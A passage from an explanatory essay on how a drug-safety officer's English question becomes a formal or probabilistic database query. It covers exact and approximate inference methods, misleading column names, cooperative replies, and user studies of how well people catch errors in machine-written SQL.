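**Karp-Luby sampling.** Drawing worlds at random works badly for rare events. If the answer is one in a million, 10,000 worlds will probably contain no example. Richard Karp and Michael Luby found a way to sample only worlds in which the query is true. For Ana and Ben it works like this:

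1. Add up the probabilities of the three links: 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. This counts a world twice if two links hold in it.
2. Choose a link at random, in proportion to its probability, and draw a world in which it holds.
3. Count the world as a hit only if the chosen link is the first in the list that holds there. This removes the double counting.
4. Multiply the share of hits by 0.75.

In the long run two-thirds of the worlds are hits, which gives 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5. With 5,000 samples, the standard error is about 1% of the answer. However rare the event, the share of hits can never fall below one divided by the number of links, so the number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of links. This is probably the best general method for the officer's query, but it depends on the query being positive. She could find the probability that *no* patient had a serious reaction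 by subtracting the result from 1, but if harm is almost certain, a 1% error in the probability of harm can be many times larger than the probability of no harm.

**Knowledge compilation.** A system can also write out the query's lineage, the formula that states which combinations of rows make it true, and rearrange it so that the arithmetic becomes easy. The three links for Ana and Ben become

(R ∧ (B ∨ (¬B ∧ A))) ∨ (¬R ∧ B ∧ F)

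Here A means that Ana took the drug, B that Ben took it, R that rashes are serious, and F that faints are serious. In this form, the two sides of each ∨ can never both be true, so the program can add their probabilities. The parts joined by each ∧ share no facts, so the program can multiply their probabilities. The result is 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If a probability changes, the program just repeats the arithmetic with the new number.

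*Solving a Special Case of the Intensional vs Extensional Conjecture* (Monet, 2019) showed how to build such formulas in polynomial time for a class of queries that researchers had proposed as counterexamples. Experts had long thought that, for some safe queries, this approach could not match methods that work on the query itself and cancel terms by adding and subtracting overlaps. For unsafe queries, the rearranged formula may grow exponentially.

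**Lifted inference.** If individuals are interchangeable, a program can reason about how many there are instead of considering them one by one. Suppose each of n patients took the drug with probability t, each had any given reaction with probability h, and each of m reactions is serious with probability s. Then the probability that nobody who took the drug had a serious reaction is

Σ C(m,j) sʲ (1 − s)ᵐ⁻ʲ × [1 − t(1 − (1 − h)ʲ)]ⁿ, summed over j from 0 to m

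where j is the number of serious reactions and C(m,j) the number of ways to choose them. With 1,000 patients and 20 reactions there are 21,020 uncertain rows, but the sum has only 21 terms. Kenig and Suciu cite a general result by Guy Van den Broeck and colleagues, which covers every first-order query with two variables if all the rows in a table have the same probability. This is useful for a rough estimate about a population. It no longer applies once the hospital enters what it knows about Ana and Ben as individuals.

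**Bounded structure.** The links between Ana, Ben and their reactions form the chain Ana, rash, Ben, faint. We can count the worlds in which no link holds by adding one fact at a time. If the newest fact is false, the facts before it can be in any allowed state. If it is true, its neighbour must be false, and the facts before that neighbour can be in any allowed state. Each count is therefore the sum of the previous two, which gives 2, 3, 5 and 8 for chains of one to four facts. A chain of 100 facts has 2¹⁰⁰ worlds, but the count takes only about 100 additions.

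This also works for databases that resemble a tree more than a chain. Antoine Amarilli and colleagues proved that every query the dichotomy covers is easy on data of bounded treewidth. Treewidth measures how far a network is from being a tree. Hospital records are unlikely to qualify if they contain many reactions that each affect thousands of patients.

When none of this applies, a system can use a method without a guarantee. *The Quantified Boolean Bayesian Network* (Coppola, 2024) uses belief propagation, which repeatedly updates each variable's estimate from its neighbours' estimates. One pass takes time proportional to N × 2ⁿ, where N is the number of variables and n is the largest number of inputs to any one of them. With 1,000 variables and at most five inputs each, that is about 32,000 units of work, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for checking every world. If the connections form loops, the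 same evidence can return to a variable and count twice. Coppola concedes that the estimates may never settle, though in practice they often do.

### Training a network to give the answers

This problem is much larger for the Scientist AI, because its variables cover everything a short text can describe. Bengio and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difficulty with the example of wet grass. It is easy to estimate how likely the grass is to be wet if it rains. It is harder to estimate how likely rain is if the grass is wet, because a system has to consider every other explanation, including snow, sleet and sprinklers, and all their combinations.

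Their solution is amortized inference, in which a neural network learns to approximate the answers. Training takes a lot of computation, but each answer afterwards takes little. The world model can keep generating practice examples, so computing power limits the network's accuracy, rather than the supply of real data. They compare this to Go, whose rules fit on a page. Perfect play is out of reach, but a network trained on games generated from the rules became better than any human.

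If the training error reached exactly zero, the network would return the right probabilities. With finite training, it can get the details of a good explanation slightly wrong or miss the explanation altogether. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to looking for every mountain in the world with poor eyesight and an altimeter. If the search missed the possibility of a contaminated batch, the network might give the officer a confident answer that leaves it out. They suggest supplying all the theories that scientists have already proposed, which seems sensible but doesn't help with a new kind of harm.

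Limited computing power can also bias the system's beliefs. If inference under a theory takes a lot of computation, the network will tend to underestimate how well that theory fits the data, so theories that need less computation gain weight. Bengio and colleagues point out that scientists do something similar when they use chemistry instead of quantum physics for large molecules. This is reasonable when the easier theory is nearly right, but the system could also give a true theory too little weight just because its consequences are hard to compute.

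The 2026 design adds an Explainer, which proposes a small set of relevant statements, such as "the batch was contaminated". The Predictor estimates how likely these statements are, and the system averages the Predictor's answers over several sets. Bengio and colleagues also recommend a safety margin. If the limit for harm is 0.1 and the network's error is at most 0.03, the guardrail should approve only actions with an estimate below 0.07.

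However, nobody knows that the error is at most 0.03. Karp-Luby sampling gives an error bound for the query the officer asked, and she can tighten it by drawing more samples. The Scientist AI has no such bound. Its designers assume that large errors become rare among users' queries as training continues. They accept that after any finite amount of training the network may still be overconfident on some queries, and they leave measuring this uncertainty to future work. If #P-hard problems stay hard even after unlimited preparation, no network of manageable size can be exactly right on all of them, so some errors are unavoidable. Even if the average error over many queries is small, the error for the officer's drug may be large.

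The exact answer to the officer's question is just as hard to compute whether the question is asked in English or in a formal language. But a formal query lets a program test in advance whether exact computation will be fast, whereas the network returns a number equally quickly for easy and hard questions. Formal queries can also be used to check the network, since small cases have exact answers. LawZero could give a trained Predictor a description of Ana, Ben and their reactions, and see whether it answers 0.5 or 0.578.

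## What a correct query can still get wrong

Suppose the parser chose the intended parse, no record is missing, and the system computed the exact answer. The officer's query returns "false", and a benchmark would mark the query as correct, but she can still come away with a false belief. Comparing her query with a reference query wouldn't reveal the problem, because the person who wrote the reference query used the same columns.

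### Suggestive names

In 1976, Drew McDermott, who later criticised logic-based AI, warned researchers about "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what a programmer hopes a piece of code does. Mitchell (2021) quotes his example in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. A researcher who calls the main loop of his program UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question". McDermott said the researcher should call it G0034 and see whether he can still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. According to a summary by Ireson-Paine, McDermott's paper, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, spends three pages on the misuse of "is a", the relation that Cyc writes as `isa`.

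The same test works on the officer's query:

∃x∃y Took(x) ∧ Had(x,y) ∧ G0034(y)

Renaming the table G0034 doesn't change the answer the database returns. What G0034 means depends on which reactions people put in the table and what rule they follow. Most readers would have assumed they knew the rule from the old name, and a semantic parser relies on the name too.

In drug safety, the rule probably comes from a regulator. FDA's *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995), an international guideline that the US Food and Drug Administration published, warns that "serious" and "severe" are not synonyms. "Severe" describes how intense a reaction is, while "serious" depends on its outcome. The agency's current list, FDA's *What is a Serious Adverse Event?*, includes death, danger to life, admission to hospital, lasting disability and birth defects, plus other events that may endanger the patient. A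 patient might draw the line elsewhere:

| Reaction | Serious to the regulator? | Serious to the patient? |
|---|---|---|
| Agonising headache that soon passes | Usually not | Probably |
| Seizure at home, no hospital stay | Yes | Probably |
| Brief faint, followed by a night in hospital | Yes | Perhaps not |

The name "Reaction" can also mislead. The 1995 guideline defines an adverse event as anything bad that happens to a patient given a drug, whatever the cause, and an adverse reaction as an event that the drug may reasonably have caused. If nurses enter every seizure on the ward in the Had table, the table records events rather than reactions, and the officer's query will count a seizure that Ben would have had without the drug.

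A misreading of a database field can spread widely, as happened with a US government file. The Social Security Administration, which pays state pensions, has a database called the Numident that covers every Social Security number ever issued. In February 2025, Elon Musk shared a table of about 20 million people listed in the agency's records as over 100 with no known death. According to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, 1.3 million of them were listed as being in their 150s. President Trump claimed that dead people were receiving payments. Fortune (2025) reported that the agency's acting head contradicted him, explaining that these people had a number but no date of death on file. The Social Security Administration's *Social Security Addressing Aged Records* (2025) repeated that they "may not be receiving benefits".

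The count was about right. The agency's inspector general had already found 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier with no death information, when about 86,000 people in the country were 100 or older. According to SSA OIG's *Numberholders Age 100 or Older Who Did Not Have Death Information* (2023), about 44,000 of the 18.9 million were receiving payments. Most of the rest had probably died decades earlier, before electronic reporting. About 1.7 million had more than one Social Security number, and staff had entered the death under only one of them. The agency collects death information to run its programmes, so an empty field meant only that nobody had entered a death.

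The opposite error occurred two months later, when the agency added 6,231 immigrants to its death records because their parole, a temporary permission to be in the country, had ended. Sources told CBS News (*Trump administration invalidates Social Security numbers of immigrants*) that the entries had false dates of death and that the agency had renamed its "death master file" the "ineligible master file". Despite the new name, a query for deaths would still have counted these people as dead. According to a letter from SSA OIG (2025), the agency reversed the entries in early June and later that month created a separate indicator for people without current immigration status.

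### Questions with a false assumption

A literal answer can mislead even when every column means what the user thinks. In *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions*, a paper from the late 1970s, Kaplan imagines a user asking a database which students got an F in the course CIS500 in spring 1977. The system returns "nil", the empty set. The user asks whether anyone failed and gets "no", then asks how many passed and gets "zero". The user learns that the course wasn't held that term only after asking a fourth question, whether it took place.

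Kaplan calls this stonewalling. The philosopher Paul Grice had proposed that people in a conversation expect each other to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to give as much information as the purpose requires. "Zero" is truthful but gives too little information. It also misleads, because a listener who expects cooperation will infer that the course took place.

Kaplan distinguishes two kinds of assumption. A presupposition follows from every direct answer to a question. "What day does John go to his weekly piano lesson?" presupposes that John takes weekly lessons, because naming any day implies it. A presumption only has to follow from all but one of the direct answers. "Did Sandy pass the prelims?" presumes that Sandy took these exams, because "yes" implies it, though "no" does not. Anyone who thought Sandy hadn't taken them would already know the answer and have no reason to ask, so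 asking is evidence that the person believes Sandy took them.

His system, CO-OP, used this to correct its users. It represented a question as a network of sets joined by relations. If the whole query found nothing, CO-OP ran every connected part of it as a query of its own and reported the smallest part that came back empty. Suppose the officer asks whether any patient who took a new drug, B, had a serious reaction. The parts would be:

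| Part of the query | Reply if it finds nothing |
|---|---|
| Took | I don't know of any patients who took drug B |
| Had | I don't know of any reactions |
| Serious | I don't know of any serious reactions |
| Took, Had | I don't know of any patients who took drug B and had a reaction |
| Had, Serious | I don't know of any patients who had a serious reaction |

If nobody has taken drug B, she learns that instead of getting a reassuring "false". The method takes little computation because the extra queries run only when the first one fails, and it needs no medical knowledge beyond the database and the dictionary. The phrase "I don't know of any" is also well chosen, because it refers only to the records and leaves open what happened outside them.

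However, CO-OP checked assumptions only after an empty result, and a query that returns "true" can hide the same mistake. For example, the officer's check that every patient on the drug had a clear follow-up visit returns "true" for a drug that nobody has taken, because no patient violates it. The hospital would have to run ∃x Took(x) alongside every query of this form.

### Purposes and common ground

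The most useful reply may also go beyond the question, because people ask questions for a reason. In Kaplan's sample session, the head of a computer science department is looking for research money and asks what NASA Headquarters sponsors in numerical methods. The database has no match, and CO-OP finds no false assumption in the question, so it offers to list everything that NASA Headquarters sponsors. *The Architecture of a Cooperative Respondent* reports that in transcripts of natural dialogue, a cooperative reply typically combines several acts, such as answering the question, pointing out a misconception and suggesting another course of action.

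A good reply to the officer might be, "No serious reaction is on file, but only three patients have taken drug B, and two of them have had no follow-up visit." Every fact in this reply comes from the database, but to select these facts, a system needs the information that she is deciding whether the drug is safe. The same facts would be irrelevant if she were checking the clerks' typing.

Linguists use the term "common ground" for what two speakers both take for granted. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, treats it as the shared part of the speakers' world models, including their beliefs about each other. When one person says "he will come", both use the common ground to work out that "he" is Fred, and both then add to it that the speaker expects Fred to come. If their versions of the common ground begin to differ, they stop and repair the misunderstanding.

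Worden proposes putting an explicit common-ground module between the user and the language model. It would store facts in symbols with defined meanings, update them with each sentence and prompt the user for clarification when something didn't fit. He wants engineers to write the module as conventional software so that they can prove properties of it. For the same reason, he worries about the short-term plan to use neural networks in the Scientist AI. For the officer, the module might store "we are deciding whether to keep prescribing drug B" and "'serious' has the regulator's definition".

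This is a sensible goal, but the module would have to translate everything the user and the model write into symbols, so it would itself be a semantic parser, with a parser's errors. Worden acknowledges that this is a difficult research problem. He also argues that language models have no common ground because they contain patterns of words and no facts. That seems too strong. A model that keeps track of who "he" is through a long conversation has something that serves at least part of the purpose of common ground, even if nobody can inspect it or prove that it is stable.

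### Admissions as a stand-in for harm

A column can have an honest name and a clear definition and still record only a sign of what the officer cares about. Suppose she wants to know what share of patients drug A harms, and the best column available records hospital admissions. Let h be the share of patients who come to harm, a the probability that a harmed patient is admitted, and b the probability that an unharmed patient is admitted anyway. The admission rate r is then

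r = h × a + (1 − h) × b

and solving for h gives

h = (r − b) / (a − b)

If 5% of the patients on drug A go into hospital, the share who come to harm could be any of these:

| Harmed patients admitted (a) | Unharmed patients admitted (b) | Share harmed (h) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 3.4% |
| 40% | 2% | 7.9% |
| 90% | 4% | 1.2% |

The query "what share of patients on drug A went into hospital?" can return an exact answer, such as 5%, and still mislead the person who asked, even if nobody has manipulated the figures. If a ward runs out of beds, it will admit fewer patients harmed by the drug, and the drug will look safer that month.

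Hospital admissions are a better stand-in for harm when the query compares two drugs. Suppose harmed patients are more likely to be admitted than unharmed ones, and each group's chance of admission is the same for both drugs. Then the drug with the higher admission rate also harms a larger share of its patients. This fails if doctors give drug A mainly to frail patients, who are admitted more often whatever they take.

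A stand-in can also be reliable in only one direction. The Social Security auditors inferred that people over 100 were dead if they received no payments and had no reported earnings in the past 50 years, as was true of 98% of the 18.9 million. That inference is reasonable at such an age, but reported earnings are poor evidence that someone is alive. SSA OIG found that from 2016 to 2020, employers and individuals reported $8.5 billion of income under 139,211 numbers belonging to people aged 100 or older. One number appeared on 405 of the wage reports. The agency set these earnings aside, mainly because the workers' details didn't match its records.

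### Does formalization only move the ambiguity?

A critic could object that a formal query is only as precise as the English definition of Serious, so the ambiguity has just moved from the officer's sentence to the hospital's documentation.

A correct query can still depend on an ambiguous term, as the FDA's definitions of a "serious" reaction show. The 1995 guideline covers reactions that require a hospital stay, while the current list covers any admission that resulted from the event. A patient whom a cautious doctor keeps in overnight may therefore meet the second definition but not the first. The guideline also leaves some important medical events to "medical and scientific judgment", so two doctors can classify the same reaction differently while both follow it.

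But people can find an ambiguity in a definition, settle it once and reuse the result, as the officer and her colleagues could with Serious. For example, the guideline counts an event as "life-threatening" only if the patient was at risk of death at the time, not if the event might have been fatal in a more severe form. The separate immigration indicator also removed an ambiguity, by giving two different facts their own fields. A free-text system that learned "serious" from use, through semantic anchoring, would have no definition that anyone could edit.

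This reply holds only if people enter the data according to the definition and someone has a reason to correct it. In 2015, the Social Security auditors had reported 6.5 million missing deaths. The agency later filled in about 1.5 million but decided against marking the others as presumed dead, because it expected that to cost up to $9.7 million and bring little benefit. The decision was defensible for paying pensions, because almost none of these people were receiving money. It became a problem when other people used the same field to answer a different question.

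Reusing a definition is risky for the same reason. The FDA's definition of "serious" is used to help decide which reactions companies must report urgently, within 7 days for some fatal or life-threatening reactions and 15 days for other cases. The reaction must also be "unexpected", meaning its nature or severity doesn't match the existing product information, so a well-documented fatal reaction can count as expected. If the officer queries only a database of urgent reports, she will miss the serious reactions that were expected.

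The hospital could avoid some of these problems by recording which criterion each reaction met, instead of a single yes or no. The officer could then search for deaths alone, which leave little to dispute, and give a colleague the cases that rested on a doctor's judgement. The hospital would still need a separate column for pain to answer patients who want to know how much a reaction hurts.

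## Whether people can check the query

The officer can correct a missing join or a misleading column only if she notices it. In user studies so far, people who read a formal query directly missed many errors, even when they knew the language. Some aids helped a lot in some studies, but most of these studies had 30 participants or fewer.

### Reading the formal text

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can tell if a rule written in signal temporal logic, which adds numbers and time limits to temporal logic, is valid. The 62 participants saw positions in a game of capture the flag, each with a rule that restricted what the blue team could do. A rule was valid if every plan that satisfied it won the game for blue. Participants could answer that the rule was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that some plans satisfied it and still lost.

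Participants in the study by Siu and colleagues were right 45% of the time, while random guessing would give about 33%. They usually recognised valid rules, but when a rule allowed blue to lose, which is the more dangerous case to misjudge, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. The 13 participants who knew formal methods well were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Replacing the symbols with English words did not significantly improve accuracy, although participants preferred the English version.

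This task is harder than the officer's, because participants had to work out everything that a rule allows, while she mainly needs to know what her query says. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested something closer to plain reading. They started the project after a robotics talk whose introduction to linear temporal logic contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience spotted. They asked people who had studied or used this logic to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas:

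| Participants | Errors from logic to English | Errors from English to logic |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, a year later | 24% | 47% |

Reading was much easier than writing, which favours letting a parser write the formula and a person check it. But some misunderstandings affect both reading and writing. The hospital's rule ¬open U login requires the agent to log in at some point. Half of the 57 students misread U ("until") as allowing the second event never to happen, so they would have thought the rule permits an agent that never logs in.

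The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out G, which means "always". "Whenever the agent opens a record, it makes a note in the next step" should be G(open → X note), where X means "in the next step". Without the G, the formula applies only to the first moment, so the agent can open every later record without making a note. Someone who thinks the G is implied would probably approve a parser's formula without it.

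People who know SQL have similar trouble with SQL that a language model wrote. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) gave 20 analysts and graduate students 12 questions from BIRD. Ten wrote the queries by hand, and ten used a commercial tool based on GPT-4o and could read and edit its SQL. The tool's users took 31% less time per question but answered 46% correctly, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own SQL. That gap could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and it shrinks to 14 points when one person, for whom the tool kept timing out, is left out.

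One question was how many authors are called Adam. Four of the ten tool users submitted a query that also matched the surname Adams, so it returned 39 instead of 21, and 39 doesn't look wrong. In both groups, more than half of the wrong answers came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but that doesn't make the remaining ones easier to see.

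### Translating the query back into English

A paraphrase can help someone who can't read SQL check a query. *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts* (2018) describes a system that attaches an English phrase to each rule of its grammar and joins the phrases. The result is stilted but stays close to the query, as in "value in column Year where column Country is Greece".

A language model writes smoother paraphrases, which is a problem if it smooths over the error. Suppose the parser drops the join between Took and Had. Here are two paraphrases of the faulty query:

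- Faithful: "Is there a patient who took drug A, and did anyone at all have a serious reaction?"
- Fluent: "Did any patient who took drug A have a serious reaction?"

The fluent version repeats the officer's question word for word. A model can easily produce it by guessing what the query was meant to retrieve, and she would then approve the query.

*Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation* (Zhang, Roy and Yang, 2026) tested this check with a language model doing both the translation and the comparison. The model translated each of 305 generated queries back into a question without seeing the original question, then scored how similar the two were. The check rejected any query that scored below 4 out of 5. It caught only 43 of the 243 queries marked wrong, and gave 89 of the others a perfect 5. Some of those 89 may be correct queries mismarked by a faulty answer key, but probably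 not most of them. A person might compare the questions more carefully than the model did, but would be working from the same paraphrases.

Even a faithful paraphrase of a query repeats the names in the schema. If the Serious table lists intense reactions, the paraphrase will still use the word "serious", and the officer will take it to mean what she usually means by it.

### Explanations in steps

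A longer explanation leaves less room for an error to disappear. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*, built a system called STEPS that splits a query into its clauses, puts them in the order in which the database carries them out, and translates each one by fixed rules. In this style, the officer's faulty query might become:

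1. Take every patient in Took.
2. Pair each of them with every row of Had.
3. Keep the pairs whose reaction is in Serious.
4. Answer "true" if any pairs are left.

The second step is visibly wrong because it pairs patients with other people's reactions. She can change it to "Pair each of them with their own rows of Had". STEPS then rewrites only that clause, so the correction can't easily damage the rest of the query.

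Tian and colleagues compared STEPS with two earlier tools. DIY links words in the question to parts of the query and lets users replace those parts from drop-down menus. With MISP, users answer yes/no questions, such as whether the query should use a certain column. All 24 participants used each tool for ten minutes to work on eight tasks. Ten had never used SQL, ten knew the basics and four were fluent.

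| Tool | Tasks finished | Finished correctly | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEPS | 6.7 | 5.7 | 86% |
| DIY | 5.4 | 3.5 | 68% |
| MISP | 3.0 | 1.7 | 57% |

People who didn't know SQL did about as well with STEPS as people fluent in it, which is the most encouraging result here for the officer. However, the developers ran the test themselves and had to rebuild DIY from its published description. They also tested STEPS with a simulated user who knew the correct query and never missed an error, and it got 97.9% of a benchmark's queries right. That suggests the tool can make nearly any correction, and that people have more trouble knowing what to correct.

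An independent look at DIY and MISP was less favourable to aids of this kind. Ning and colleagues gave 26 people faulty queries to repair, as *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) reports. Participants either edited the SQL directly or had one of three aids:

| Method | Repaired correctly |
|---|---|
| Editing the SQL directly | 55% |
| Step-by-step explanation with drop-down menus (DIY) | 56% |
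| Diagram of the query (SQLVis) | 60% |
| Dialogue (MISP) | 53% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Participants disliked the dialogue most, partly because it introduced new errors. When one person asked it to change a column in the SELECT clause, it changed the join as well.

This result probably understates how much the aids can help beginners. Ning and colleagues counted a task as direct editing if the participant ignored the aid. Experienced users ignored DIY about half the time and novices only 14% of the time, so experienced users did a larger share of the work counted as direct editing. The study also used only wrong queries, so it measured how well people repair queries and could not show whether they can tell a good query from a bad one. Most participants said DIY helped them find errors, but half said it didn't help them fix any. Its menus could only replace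 parts of a query, so users had to write SQL to add a missing condition.

Zhang and colleagues tested error detection directly. Their system, DecoVal, splits a long query into smaller queries, or blocks, that together are equivalent to it. Each block comes with its own question and a description of its inputs. One example query looks for sales of less than 20% of the average quantity for the same part. If the parser omits "for the same part", the whole query still looks plausible. In the split version, one block should return the threshold for a given part, but its SQL doesn't refer to a part.

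Twenty students who knew SQL each judged one query whole and one in blocks. They caught 4 of 11 wrong queries when they saw them whole and 10 of 11 in blocks, and they accepted every correct query either way. The difference is large, though the sample is small. Checking a wrong query took longer in blocks, about 15 minutes compared with 8 minutes whole, although a user could stop at the first bad block.

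Blocks can also hide errors. In one query, a join kept rows without a match, and a later step turned their blanks into extra rows in the result. Each block looked right by itself, and a language model accepted them all when it checked them separately, but it rejected the query when it checked the whole. A language model also writes the question for each block. If that question fits the faulty SQL, the user faces the same problem as with a fluent paraphrase. The officer couldn't use DecoVal anyway, because the blocks are in SQL.

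### Highlights and sample results

Some tools draw links between the words of a question and the parts of the query, or mark the table cells the query used. The 2018 system for web tables marks cells so that users can quickly dismiss a bad candidate query instead of reading every paraphrase. A link from "serious" to a column called `sev` would at least show the officer which column the parser chose.

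Ipeirotis and Zheng describe a study of SQLucid, which combines such links with explanations and direct editing. Its 30 participants completed 85% of their tasks correctly, compared with 67% for DIY and 56% for MISP. Because SQLucid has several aids, the study can't show how much the links contributed. A word without a link warns the user that the parser ignored it, but links don't help with anything the question leaves out. The officer wrote nothing about dates, so she would see no unlinked word to warn her.

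Sample results have a different weakness, because most samples don't contain the case that would expose an error. DIY runs each part of a query on a small sample of the data, and one of Ning and colleagues' participants did realize something was wrong when an intermediate result was empty. But even the hospital's own records wouldn't expose the officer's error, since the query returns "true" on them with or without the join. A sample is much more useful if someone chooses it so that the candidate parses give different results.

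### Choosing the right answer instead of the right query

*Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) introduces APEL, a system designed for people who can't read code. APEL generates a tiny database and runs all the candidate parses on it. The user then picks the correct result without ever seeing a query.

One of their questions asks for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A faulty candidate lists the first names of cat owners and the first names of dog owners, and returns the names on both lists. Even experts may miss the mistake in the SQL. Now suppose APEL shows this database:

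| Student | Pets |
|---|---|
| Alice Jones | Dog |
| Alice Smith | Cat |
| Bob Lee | Cat and dog |

The correct query returns Bob. The faulty one returns Alice and Bob, because the name "Alice" is on both lists even though neither Alice has both pets. Anyone who understands the question can see that the answer is Bob.

People sometimes click on the wrong answer, so APEL doesn't throw out a candidate after one response. It updates the probability of each candidate s by Bayes' rule:

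p(s | r) ∝ p(s) × p(r | s(i))

Here i is the invented database, s(i) is the result that s returns on it, and r is the user's choice. The last term is the probability that the user would choose r if s(i) were the correct result.

Suppose the parser gives the faulty query a probability of 0.6 and the correct one 0.4. The user chooses between the two queries' results and "none of the above", picking the right answer with a probability of 0.8 and each of the others with 0.1. If she chooses Bob, the correct query's result, the correct query gets a weight of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and the faulty one 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Dividing by their sum gives the correct query a probability of 0.32 / 0.38, or about 84%. If she also answers correctly on a second database where the two queries return different results, this rises to about 98%.

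APEL generates many large random databases and keeps the one whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most. It then removes rows until the database is small enough for a person to understand. The databases in the human trial had eight rows on average.

In that trial, 11 university students with no SQL experience and no computer science degree worked on 240 questions from Spider. Two or three students worked on each question.

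| Source of the query | Correct |
|---|---|
| Codex, the language model that wrote the candidates | 59% |
| Codex plus the students' answers | 75% |
| The database-trained annotators who wrote Spider's reference queries | 75% |

The students did better than the experts on hard questions (73% against 63%) but worse on easy ones (83% against 93%). They could not have scored above 88% overall, because none of the candidate queries was correct for the remaining questions. Two of the researchers set the standard of correctness by using APEL themselves, and they changed 61 of Spider's 240 reference queries. This may favour the method a little, though Spider's corresponding author agreed with the changes.

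The students' mistakes show where the method has trouble. Some examples required adding up long numbers. Some questions were ambiguous, such as how many friends Kyle has when there are two Kyles. In other examples, the invented data made no sense, such as ages that didn't match birthdays.

In one failure, the question asked which recording company was founded first, but the table listed only the year each orchestra was founded. The expert's query returned the company of the oldest orchestra. One student noticed that the table didn't contain the answer and said so in the comments, since APEL had no button for reporting this. A hospital could give the officer such a button, which would catch errors that comparing candidates can't reveal.

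*PleaSQLarify* (2026) also uses the user's choices to narrow down a set of candidates, but the choices are between features of the query itself. All 12 test participants had some familiarity with SQL, so the results may not apply to someone like the officer.

### Trust in fluent answers

Users may not look for errors at all if the answer is worded confidently. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) argues that the dangerous failure is a valid query that answers a different question from the one asked, with an explanation worded as confidently as a correct one. The arithmetic is right, so a reader has little reason to suspect a mistake.

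Some indirect evidence suggests that people's trust exceeds their understanding. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026), participants gave a language model's answers a median rating of 6 for trust and satisfaction, but 5 for how well they understood the fix and whether they could apply a similar one alone. However, they trusted the model less on complex queries and when they thought it lacked context. Ipeirotis and Zheng recorded what people said while they worked and found that positive remarks did not reliably predict a correct answer.

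Ratings are therefore weak evidence that an aid works. The 22 non-experts in *Explaining Natural Language Query Results* (2020) rated its explanations between 3 and 5, but they were judging the explanations, not looking for wrong queries. To measure whether explanations make people trust wrong queries too much, researchers would have to compare how often people accept wrong queries with and without a fluent explanation. The studies of STEPS, DIY and SQLucid compared whole tools, so they can't separate this effect from the tools' other effects.

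### When nobody knows the answer

A user who knows roughly how many authors are called Adam might question the number 39. But nobody knows whether drug A will harm Carla next year, so her doctor won't notice if the probability is wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) points out that explanations matter most when people can't work out the answer themselves.

APEL's approach partly carries over because its questions are about invented facts. Suppose the parser has two readings of "Will drug A seriously harm Carla next year?" One counts any night in hospital as serious harm, and the other counts only danger to life. The system could show the doctor a possible future in which Carla faints, spends a night in hospital under observation and goes home well. The doctor can say whether that would count as serious harm without forecasting anything, and her answer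 rules out one reading.

Looking at examples doesn't help people check the probabilities. Two probabilistic programs may define harm in the same way but assume different shares of bad batches, and so give Carla very different risks. The same futures are possible in both programs, so no single example can distinguish them. The doctor would have to judge the share of bad batches directly, or someone would have to check it against production records.

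Examples also reveal only differences that the schema can express, and only between the candidate queries that the parser generated. The hospital's tables have no dates, so no invented version of them can show that a seizure came before the dose. The officer could approve every example and still have a query that counts such a seizure.

Safety rules are even harder to check, because a good rule has to exclude every harmful plan, and the people in the capture-the-flag study mostly overlooked the losing plans. Siu and colleagues suggest showing users examples of what a rule permits. A program could search for the most worrying plans that satisfy the rule and show those first, so that people would judge specific plans instead of everything the rule allows. People would still miss any harm they couldn't recognise from a plan's description.

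## Forecasting questions with written resolution criteria

Forecasting platforms write questions in English rather than code and make them more precise by adding resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding the answer. The criteria specify dates, sources, thresholds and how to treat awkward cases, and a person or panel decides whatever they leave open. On Metaculus, people compete to give accurate probabilities. On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, they trade shares that usually pay $1 if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no, so the price of a share is a rough estimate of the probability of yes.

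A common check on such a question is the clairvoyance test. The question passes if someone who knows every fact about the future, but can't read your mind, could answer it without asking what you meant. "Will drug A seriously harm Carla next year?" fails, because a clairvoyant who foresees Carla fainting and spending a night in hospital would still have to ask whether that counts as serious harm.

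Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet that failed in this way, on whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat for less than $100. Near the end of 2021, it was still unclear what "regularly sell" and "restaurant" meant, so an arbiter had to decide.

### Rain in Montreal

Bengio and colleagues give "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" as an example of a statement that is either true or false. On most days it would be, but a few drops might fall in one suburb, or wet snow might turn to rain for ten minutes. Here is a version that leaves less to argue about:

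> Will it rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030? The answer is yes if the Canadian government's weather station at Montréal–Trudeau airport records at least 0.2 mm of rain from midnight to midnight, Eastern Standard Time. Freezing rain counts, but snow and ice pellets do not. If the government has not published a figure by January 15, we use the figure from the nearest other government station. If that station has no figure either, we annul the question.

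Each clause prevents one dispute and leaves room for another:

| Clause | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Airport station | A yes for rain in one distant suburb | Which station counts if this one has closed by 2030 |
| At least 0.2 mm | A yes for a few drops | Whether a later correction from 0.1 to 0.2 mm counts |
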